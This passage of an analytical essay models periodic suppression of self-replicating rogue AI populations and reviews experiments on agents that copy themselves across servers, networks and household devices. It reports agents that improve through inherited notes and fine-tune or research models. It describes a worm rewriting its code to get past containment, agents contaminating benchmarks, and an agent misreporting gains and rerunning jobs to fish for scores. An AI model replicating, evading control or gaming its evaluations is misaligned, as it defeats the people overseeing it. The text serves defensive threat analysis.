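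Both figures are based on the assumption that misses are independent. That assumption is optimistic about the chance of two misses in a row, because whatever made the defender miss one round, such as a new hiding method or a dispute between governments, may well persist into the next.

### Copies and know-how

The analysis so far covers only the number of copies. The survivors keep their weights and know-how, so a defender has to deal with their know-how as well as their number. Both grow between rounds, but a round usually reduces only the number of copies.

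Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems that can help to add others, and they do not count copying weights as growth. This is the right way to measure how many agents are at work, but it leaves out unused copies of weights and notes on a disk, which a surviving agent can put back into use as soon as it finds a machine. A defender's count of running agents can therefore fall to almost zero while the means to rebuild remain intact.

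As a first approximation, the harm a population of rogue AIs can do is the number of copies multiplied by the capability of each copy. If rounds of suppression keep the number of copies constant while each copy's capability doubles every six months, the harm they can do grows 16-fold in two years, but someone tracking only the number of copies would conclude that the strategy was working.

In this simple case, the defender can offset the growth in capability by striking slightly more often. To hold harm level, the number of copies has to halve every six months. With D at seven days and s at 0.1, this requires a strike every 22.4 days instead of every 23.3. The schedule hardly changes because the number of copies doubles much faster than their capability does.

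The remedy works only while harm is proportional to the number of copies. It fails once a single copy can cause a disaster, such as by finding a serious flaw in the software that runs a power grid, because it then matters little whether 1,000 copies are running or 60. Capability also affects the other terms in the formula. Copies that are better at breaking into computers double faster, and copies that are better at hiding are more likely to survive suppression. If the doubling time D fell from 7 days to 3.5 and the survival fraction s rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the longest safe interval would drop from 23 days to 8. These indirect effects threaten the schedule much more than the extra harm each copy can do.

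### If the defender improves too

The worked examples are too pessimistic because they assume that only the adversary improves. How many copies survive a round depends on how well they hide compared with how well the defender searches. If s depends on that gap and both sides improve equally fast, s stays constant. The same is true of D, because how quickly the population spreads depends on its skill at breaking in compared with the defences of the machines it attacks. If s and D both stay constant, a 14-day schedule that works this year will still work in ten years, when both sides may be far more capable.

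"Equally fast" can mean that both sides multiply their skill by the same factor or that both add the same amount. The distinction matters because, as Hirshleifer (1989) explains in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, success in a conflict may depend on either the ratio of the two sides' efforts or the difference between them. Suppose the adversary's skill is 1, the defender's is 9, and s is 0.1. Under a ratio rule in which s is the adversary's share of the total skill, s stays at 0.1 if both sides double. If both instead gain 8 points, s rises to 0.35, so the defender loses ground despite matching the adversary's gain. Under a difference rule, s doesn't change if both gain 8 points. If both double, the defender's lead widens from 8 points to 16 and, with a standard S-shaped curve, s falls to about 0.01. We can't know which rule applies without data from real rounds.

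When both sides grow equally, the advantage can shift first to the attacker and then to the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied simple models of invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growing investment by the two sides favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability x. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, and there are on average 100 · x · (1 − x) of these. That is 9 flaws when x is 0.1, 25 when x is 0.5, 9 again at 0.9 and 1 at 0.99. If rogue AI appeared while growth still favoured the attacker, rounds of suppression could become less effective for some time before they became more effective, and the defender would have to survive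 that period first.

The later part of the curve also depends on defenders investing in defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this objection to Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. Leading technology companies can be expected to invest, but many other organisations may not. This is a serious gap against a rogue population, which does not need to beat the best defenders and can survive on computers whose owners never update them. The unreachable copies in the earlier table would be on those computers.

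Other models are less favorable to the defender. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) starts with an attacker of fixed capability, then lets both sides accumulate capability. In the rare system-wide failures that the paper focuses on, the attacker already had an advantage, which grew over time. The paper is about finance, and it proposes building systems that prevent such failures in advance. That would count against periodic suppression, which waits for the adversary to grow before cutting it back.

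*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds that a defender's own spending can erode its lead. In its model, an extra unit of AI may at first help the defender more than the attacker. But part of the attacker's AI works by eroding the defender's, so the attacker has more to erode as the defender relies on more AI.

A defender also can't always count on having the better model. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the leader may have little or no advantage left once a field approaches the limit of possible performance, and the outcome then depends on whether the capability inherently favours attack or defence. The same might be true of hiding and searching. If hiding is easier at the limit, s would stay high even against a defender with the best models.

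These models differ mostly in their assumptions about how the two sides' efforts combine. In all of them, though, equal improvement guarantees a constant s only under rather special conditions.

### A game between government and group

The formulas treat the adversary's growth as automatic, like that of bacteria. But a militant group chooses whether to build weapons, and may choose differently if it expects to lose them. The political scientist Michael Gibilisco modelled this choice in an article also titled *Mowing the grass* (2023). He begins by asking why a group builds weapons if it knows the government will destroy them, and why the government attacks if it knows the group will immediately rebuild.

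His game assumes that the government sees the group invest before deciding whether to attack, and that capacity lasts until the government spends resources to destroy it. It also has no final round, so the group always has a chance to rebuild.

When attacking and building are both costly enough that neither side can commit to doing them in every period, the game has several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that neither side would gain by leaving on its own:

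- Under deterrence, the government always attacks a group with high capacity, so the group never builds any.
- Under rampant terrorism, the group always builds and the government never attacks, because an attack would buy no quiet.
- Under mowing the grass, both sides act unpredictably. The group sometimes builds, and the government sometimes attacks.

The last of these produces the familiar cycle without any need for revenge, bluffing or mistakes. Each side acts just unpredictably enough that the other gains nothing by choosing one option over another. Higher costs then have odd effects. If building weapons becomes more expensive, the group keeps building only if its weapons last longer, so in equilibrium the government attacks less often and the group spends more of its time at high capacity. If attacking becomes more expensive for the government, the group builds less often, and there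 is less high-capacity terrorism.

Gibilisco fitted the game to data on rockets fired from Gaza. According to his abstract, changing the government's incentives in the fitted model has little long-run effect on the conflict. Changing the group's incentives to acquire capacity has more effect, but it increases either high-capacity terrorism or government attacks, which he calls a peace-making dilemma.

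Punishment, which plays no part in Gibilisco's account, could also explain the Gaza data. In *Deterrence Through Response Curves*, Berman, Khadka and colleagues studied incidents between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017 and concluded that each side hits back to keep its threats credible. They estimate that exchanges calm down to a low level of violence but not to peace, and that Israeli missile defence made the Gazan response less aggressive. So a good fit to the Gaza record does not show that Gibilisco's mechanism produced it, and it would be rash to apply his numbers to another adversary.

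### Would the game's premises hold for AI?

The premise that the government sees capacity being built would be the hardest to keep. Defenders might detect some growth in the number of copies, since each running copy uses processors, electricity and network connections. They would have much more trouble seeing that copies had shared a better way to hide, or that one had fine-tuned its weights on a rented server. Israel watched Gaza closely for years and still misjudged what Hamas could do. Deterrence also fails without this premise, because a government that cannot tell high capacity from low has to strike on a schedule or on suspicion, and an adversary that will be struck whether or not it builds has no reason to hold back.

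The second premise would hold in part. An AI population's know-how would last between rounds at least as well as a militant group's, but an attack would not necessarily destroy it. Gibilisco's puzzle then disappears, because the adversary has a reason to build if it keeps most of what it builds. In the game's terms, this favours the pattern in which the group always invests, and the government's attacks reduce only the number of copies. Defenders can still destroy some know-how without finding any copies of the AI, because notes on how to exploit a software flaw lose much of their value once everyone has fixed the flaw.

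The game's assumption of an endless horizon would fail if suppression stopped working once the adversary passed some threshold. An adversary that expected to pass it would do best to stay quiet until then. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a model with a similar result. For some parameter values, the group's best strategy is to accumulate resources forever and never attack. The review treats that outcome as unrealistic, which seems fair for human groups, whose members and funders usually want to see results. It is less clearly unrealistic for software, which has no recruits to satisfy. A defender who judged such a population by its attacks would see none, and so would have no reason to schedule a round of suppression.

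## How fast could a rogue AI population grow and learn with the model it already has?

The doubling time of a rogue AI population is still a guess, but in 2026 three research groups measured parts of it by having AI agents copy models from one test machine to another. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the copies could learn only by writing things down, passing them on or looking them up. Learning this way takes fewer resources than any other way a population could improve between rounds of suppression.

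### From server to server

In May 2026 the research group Palisade published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which covers more than 1,000 runs. An agent had to break into a server, move a model's weights and software onto it, and start a copy that answered requests. The fastest copying took place between powerful servers.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy | Rate |
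|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | – | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The counts exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. Excluding these runs makes sense here because copies that refused to spread would not add to a rogue population's growth.

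The self-replication success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, called this trajectory the new part. Hacking skill explains little of the rise, since all three Claude models took full control of the server in at least 97% of runs. The improvement came in the routine work that followed. Opus 4 transferred the weights in 22% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 86% and Opus 4.6 in 97%, though Opus 4.5 then usually failed to get the copied model working. A population that kept its old model would not improve in this way, because the gains came from new models.

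Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. In the longest test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of attempts succeeded, the population would double about every 2.4 hours. It would then recover in about eight hours from a round that removed 90% of the copies. In tests where the agents had to launch the next attack themselves, two other Qwen models succeeded in 6% of runs. At that success rate, the population would double about every 12 hours.

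Real growth would be much slower, because these figures assume an endless supply of easy targets. Palisade's servers each had one simple flaw and no defences, and they stored login details where an intruder could find them. The agent also had its target's address in advance. A real population would have to find servers it could break into that also had enough GPUs (the processors that run large models). Palisade expects this search to be the main bottleneck.

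### Through a whole network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, tested agents that had to find their own targets. Their prototype worm made news in June. In each of 15 runs, they released a single agent into a mock company network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU.

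On average, the worm installed itself on 20.4 machines, through about five generations of copies. Only 44% of individual attempts gained full control of a machine. The rest failed mostly because the model understood the weakness but made mistakes in the code to exploit it. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), put the success rate of a full attack at about 37%. The worm spread anyway, because when one copy failed against a difficult machine, others tried again in different ways.

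The population grew from one copy to about 21 in a week. It added machines at a roughly constant rate at first, then slowed as it ran short of targets and was left with the hardest ones. This averages out to a doubling every 38 hours, though the population did not double steadily. Constant growth would help a defender, because a population that adds three machines a day takes as long to regain its losses as it took to add those machines originally. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether growth would stay constant in a larger one.

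The worm's design would make it hard to clean up. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their queries to a copy that had one, and switched to another if that copy disappeared. Surviving copies could also break back into a machine after someone had cleaned it, so a round of suppression that removed the worm but left the original flaw in place might gain very little time.

The worm faced no defender in Guan and colleagues' tests. Every machine had at least one vulnerability, and none ran security software. In the main experiment, the models ran on a shared pool of GPUs, so the worm never had to wait for captured hardware. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

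### On household devices

Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, but criminals have already hijacked millions of poorly secured household devices. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, asked in October whether a rogue AI population could run on those devices instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, they tested replication on eight simulated Android devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

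The result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had left an entrance open on each device, so the model did not have to break in. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan and hostile account, quotes Anthropic's description of this as an "upper bound on real-world success". GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. It ran on a separate server because, with 744 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), it is far too large for such devices.

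None of the smaller models could yet complete the whole sequence on cheap, unfamiliar devices, although Qwen3.5-9B could set up a working model on eight of nine types of hardware it had not seen before. The smaller models also failed to make good use of a larger model when they could ask one for help. These results are consistent with Palisade's finding that a small model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen, can already complete the cycle when it has a powerful GPU, a standard server to copy itself to and a known address to attack.

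The devices are very slow. Zhou and Freeman connected 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each and ran Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, across all of them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. From the speeds they measured, the researchers estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and Gemma would take 71 to 150 hours.

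Slow hardware explains most of the difference from Palisade's times. At 0.39 tokens a second, generating roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens takes 71 to 150 hours. A server producing 100 tokens a second would generate as many in 17 to 35 minutes. The same population could therefore double within hours on fast hardware but take days on slow hardware, even if its copies learned nothing new.

### What copies gain from inherited notes

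Zhou and Freeman also tested whether copies could learn from their predecessors. They simulated a series of Qwen3.5-9B instances with identical weights. Each instance tried to set up a model on a device, then wrote notes on which strategies had worked and which had failed. Its successors started with those notes.

The first generation succeeded in 45% of attempts. With inherited notes, the rate rose to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study. The Russian account *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) also gives 84% for later generations. This large gain came from a few pages of text and required no training, new model or human help.

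The gain levelled off somewhere in that range. One likely reason is that notes help a copy avoid known mistakes but do not make it better at solving problems that no earlier copy has met. Notes should therefore help most when the next device resembles earlier ones. A population that kept meeting new kinds of hardware would have to relearn part of the job each time, though its notes would also cover more kinds over time.

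To see how this could affect a suppression schedule, suppose each attempt takes 40 hours, about the middle of the estimate for this model. Suppose also that every success adds one copy, that there are always more devices to enter, and that each round of suppression removes 90% of the copies.

| Generation | Attempts that succeed | Doubling time | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, without notes | 45% | 3.1 days | 10.3 days |
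| Later, low end | 61% | 2.4 days | 8.1 days |
| Later, high end | 84% | 1.9 days | 6.3 days |
| If every attempt succeeded | 100% | 1.7 days | 5.5 days |

Ten days is long enough for about six generations, so a population suppressed every ten days would have done most of its learning before the first round. It would then grow from one round to the next, by about three-quarters at the low end and almost fourfold at the high end. A defender who timed the first generation would wrongly conclude that a round every ten days was just enough.

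The success rate in the table cannot exceed 100%, so better notes on this one task could never shorten the safe interval below 5.5 days. A defender who struck every five days from the start would have allowed for everything the copies could learn about setting up models. An adversary whose improvement has a known limit is much easier to plan for than one that keeps improving.

Notes on how to enter a new kind of device or avoid detection have no such limit, and Zhou and Freeman did not measure how much such notes would help. Their experiment covered only the setup step, with a model that could not yet complete a full replication cycle.

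How quickly notes spread also matters. In the simulated line of descent, know-how passed from parent to offspring, so a discovery in one branch would not have helped the others. Copies of the Toronto-led worm instead posted the passwords they found to a shared store, so one copy could use a password that another had found moments earlier on a different machine. Such sharing lets all the copies benefit from one copy's discovery, but it requires them to stay in contact, and that traffic gives defenders something to trace.

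A population can also learn from security flaws that others discover and publish. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after their model's training had ended. Given access to the published advisories, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. For two of the flaws, the worm needed only one document. This kind of learning will not level off as long as people keep finding and publishing flaws. Each advisory also alerts defenders, so the gain lasts only until they fix the flaw.

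### Rewriting the scaffolding

Besides following notes, a copy can change the software it works through. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such changes could improve the performance of a model with fixed weights. The system began with one simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could edit its own program.

In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studied records of its failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. The system then tested the new version on programming tasks and kept it if it could still edit code. The system was designed to keep weaker versions because a change that brings no benefit at first may make a useful one possible later.

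The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long documents and a step for reviewing their own work. The system did worse when the researchers removed the archive or stopped the agents from improving the version that made the changes. The new features also worked with other models, so a population that changed models might be able to keep its improved scaffolding.

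Part of the gain was catching up, because Zhang and colleagues started with a deliberately bare agent that had just two tools. A human programmer could have added some of the same features in an afternoon. A rogue population that already ran on well-designed scaffolding would have less to gain. The system also relied on benchmarks with known right answers. A replicating agent can easily test whether a new copy starts, but learning to hide is harder. A copy that a defender deletes cannot record what gave it away, so the others would have to infer it from which copies survived.

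Other research systems are less restricted than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which could not alter its own procedure for choosing and testing new versions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, covers Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and changes its tools while it works on a task. That approach would suit a hunted population better than one that requires a long series of tests. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents improve by sharing experience. All of these systems ran on secure hardware, and none had to improve while someone was trying to remove it.

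The Toronto-led worm modified its own code slightly under more realistic conditions. Its makers had not told it to improve its code, and the design did not depend on its doing so, but it sometimes rewrote parts of its code to get past security controls on the test machines. Guan and colleagues responded by putting every containment measure outside the machines the worm could reach. They do not report that these changes made later copies more capable, so this is evidence that a worm may rewrite itself, but little evidence of how much it would gain.

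Slow hardware would be a serious obstacle to this kind of improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that one round of rewriting takes a million tokens. A copy of Gemma running on 15 TV boxes would need about a month per round. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, two at a time, which would take more than three years at that speed. A population could split the testing among thousands of copies, but each new version builds on earlier ones, so some of the delay would remain. With a few good GPUs, the population could do the same work far sooner.

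### What two million hijacked devices could run

Having many more cheap devices would not make each copy any faster. Zhou and Freeman estimated what a very large population could do using the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. If 15 devices together run one copy of Gemma, two million could run about 133,000 copies. But they estimate that the whole fleet would have only as much computing power as roughly 40 H100s, an older type of data-centre GPU.

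Palisade put the rental price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so anyone with a cloud account could get the same computing power by renting forty for about $100 to $160 an hour. That would be enough to run 20 copies of Qwen3.5-122B. The estimate may overstate what the TV boxes could do, since those in the experiment sat on one local network, and boxes in different homes would take longer to exchange data. But a real population could also capture better machines, and if it could break into one well-equipped data centre, it would have little need for two million TV boxes.

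Tom's Hardware adds that, at the fastest setup time of 28 hours, infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of work by AI agents. The sum is right but misleading, because the copies would work in parallel. Growing from one device to two million takes 21 doublings, which would take less than four weeks if the population doubled every 28 hours. At the doubling times in the table above for the first three success rates, it would take between 40 and 65 days. Such growth would require a steady supply of vulnerable devices and no interference, but the amount of labour would not prevent it.

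A stronger objection is that such a fleet would be easy to notice. Models are several gigabytes, and a model spread over 15 devices needs constant communication among them. Tom's Hardware expects the traffic to make the activity very easy to detect, even if new copies downloaded their weights from a public site. Ordinary worms, by contrast, are small and can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes.

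A population could combine the two approaches, using conventional code for routine infections and a model only when that code failed. It would then need far fewer copies of the model and could mostly spread as fast as ordinary malware. A rogue population could therefore grow faster than the setup times of several days suggest.

A large population of slow copies could also learn faster than any one copy could alone. If each of 133,000 copies took about 110 hours to attempt to set up a new device, the population would make about 29,000 attempts a day. If the copies pooled their notes, a rare success in one home could soon help all the others. The weak hardware would still limit how deeply any copy could think about a problem and leave little power for further training.

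### How soon could this happen?

These experiments became part of a public argument about how close the danger is. In September, before Anthropic published its study, Dario Amodei forecast a persistent botnet within six to 12 months. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that he estimated the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis, and he found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The same article quotes Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, who was worried about a worm that could improvise ways into new devices and thought that one with no central service might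 be difficult to contain.

Martin is right about what the experiments showed. No small model replicated on real household devices, and the large model that completed the full sequence needed an open entry point and its own server. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres either. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells closed models and competes with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. Freedom Bunker accuses it of building a case for restrictions on open-weight models. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on them.

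But Amodei was making a forecast, which a test of today's models cannot refute. It is better to check whether the trend supports his dates. Zhou and Freeman projected that if small models kept improving at their past rate, a model with up to 30 billion parameters could reach the level needed for autonomous replication by the end of 2026, which is only weeks away.

Their projection assumes that a small model will be able to replicate once it matches GLM-5.2 on an index of general capability. Palisade's results give reason to doubt that the ability to replicate tracks general capability so closely. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out a month apart, but Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in only 33%, no better than an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. The projected date could therefore be too early or too late. Even if it is right, a model that can replicate would still need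 days to set up each device and would face real defences for the first time. Controlling the internet would take far more than the ability to replicate, and none of the experiments supports a timetable as short as six months for it.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider AI that spreads by itself, given the incidents of the previous three months, but said that nobody yet knew how likely it was. The Anthropic researchers were less certain about what form it would take than the headlines suggested. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they describe a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices as one possibility, and a powerful hacking model that quickly breaks into data centres as another. They advise people to make their systems harder to enter,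 but also to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay". A defender who accepted that advice would need a schedule for suppressing the replicators, and the two forms could require very different schedules.

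## How much could it gain by fine-tuning itself or doing its own AI research?

Notes and scaffolding don't change a model's weights. A rogue population could go further by fine-tuning its model or finding better ways to train one. AI agents can already fine-tune small models without human help, and on narrow skills they sometimes beat the companies that made the models. They are much worse at original research. Hardware would limit a rogue population even more, because a frontier training run takes over ten thousand times more computing power than a large botnet of household devices could supply in a month.

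### What fine-tuning takes

A population that runs an open-weight model already has the weights it needs to fine-tune itself. If it uses a closed model through an online service, it can change that model only in the ways the developer allows, if any.

Fine-tuning also needs something for the model to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples that pair a request with a good answer, and adjusts the model's weights to make the good answers more likely. Reinforcement learning does not need example answers. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This takes more computing power because the model has to generate the attempts, and it works only for tasks that a program can score.

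Training takes more memory than running a model, because the computer has to store how each weight should change as well as the weight itself. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the fine-tuned model uses

W′ = W + B · A

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. W then holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The correction therefore fits in a small file that copies of the AI could easily share.

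The population also has to test the trained model on problems that were not in the training data. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the model has learned a skill or memorised answers. The test should also cover the model's other skills, since training on one can weaken the others.

### How well agents train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can post-train a model on their own. Post-training, which is mostly fine-tuning, turns a base model that has learned only to continue text into a useful assistant. Each agent had to post-train one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, to do well on one of seven benchmarks. It was given internet access and one H100 GPU for ten hours, but no starter code, training data or human help.

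In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. It searched the web for training data, wrote a filter to keep out the test questions, and began training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, found a missing file, and trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in 9 hours 20 minutes. The agent's use of Opus cost $4.62, and renting the GPU for such a run costs up to about $30.

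Household devices are a poor substitute for that GPU. Zhou and Freeman estimate that two million of them match about 40 H100s, or 50,000 devices per H100. At that rate, a group of 15 TV boxes would take nearly four years to do a job that takes an H100 ten hours, even if the job fitted in their memory. A population that can pay for one good server, or break into one, could fine-tune a small model overnight.

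When the benchmark came out in March, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% for the base models to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Newer agents do considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper on improving such agents, gives scores for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Who post-trained Qwen3-4B | Weighted average | Function calling | School maths | Competition maths |
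|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5% | 0% | 21.1% | – |
| Agent running GPT-5.5 | 27.5% | 46.0% | 64.0% | 5.0% |
| Agent running Kimi K3 | 30.3% | 0% | 76.4% | 18.9% |
| Agent running Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 51.5% | 16.7% |
| Agent running GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 15.0% |
| The model's developer | 44.8% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 26.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed an average of 36% across all four base models. The two figures are only loosely comparable, but the improvement is large.

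A rogue population should expect much smaller gains than these. Base models often give the right answer in the wrong form. Putting a few examples in the prompt raised their average score from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training, and Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions. A rogue population would probably be running a model that had already been through its developer's post-training, so it would already have this easy gain, and only improvements beyond the developer's version would help it.

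Agents have fine-tuned models to beat the developers' own versions on narrow skills. One agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a benchmark of function calling, which means choosing a software tool and giving it exactly the right inputs. Google's version scored 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat the developer's version of Qwen3-4B. The developers had used thousands of GPU-hours, but they wanted a general assistant, while the agents could focus entirely on one skill. On competition maths, which demands longer reasoning, no agent in the table came close to the developer's version.

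A narrow skill such as function calling can still be dangerous, because it is much of what an agent does when it operates other software. Fine-tuning would help a population most with tasks it repeats thousands of times and can easily check, such as setting up a model on a new device. It would help less with hiding, since a deleted copy cannot report what gave it away. A population could practise against security software that anyone can buy, but not against methods that defenders keep secret.

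The agents also cheated. Rank and colleagues' automated judge flagged Opus 4.6 for contaminating its training data with test material in 12 of 84 runs. An agent running MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of a science test, each repeated ten times. Another, running Kimi K2.5, gave up on training and submitted the developer's model instead. The benchmark gave flagged runs the base model's score, but a rogue population would have to detect cheating itself. Otherwise, copies might adopt a file that raised their test scores without making them better at the job.

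Agents are likely to keep getting better at fine-tuning models, partly because researchers are working on it directly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise PostTrainBench scores by organising how an agent searches for data, plans and keeps records. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks that developers can use to train this skill into a model's weights. If they release those weights, anyone running the model gets a better fine-tuner.

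Agents also do this work inside AI companies. GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Sol had an AI lab's resources, which a rogue population evading suppression would not have.

### Can agents do original research?

The agents in PostTrainBench mostly applied known training methods. All of them relied on supervised fine-tuning, and only those running Claude models added any reinforcement learning. A population that could invent better methods would be less limited in how much it could improve.

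*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

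On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, though Fable 5 claimed in its write-up that it had. Both agents reran nearly identical training jobs, which let chance produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

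A rogue population could use published research instead of inventing its own methods, but Epoch's further tests suggest that this is also difficult. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper, and in a separate test Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three matched the original result. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Still, partly rebuilding a good method worked better than inventing one, so published research would be the better source of improvements for now.

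Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions with no single metric to optimize. They took the questions from two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's results as conference reviewers would. The results scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

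The agents did all the engineering unaided and proposed directions much like the authors' own. They then tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated the weak results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them, but when one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the same failures recurred.

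Agents do better on the shorter tasks that make up most research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

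Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. It also reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, the long first stage that produces a base model. That model was released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agents' share of the ideas is therefore growing from almost nothing.

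In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a study by the research organisation METR, participants tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster with the help of AI. Those using the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in eight. This provides little evidence about how agents would perform without human guidance. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency and found no clear acceleration, although two of the records already included AI contributions.

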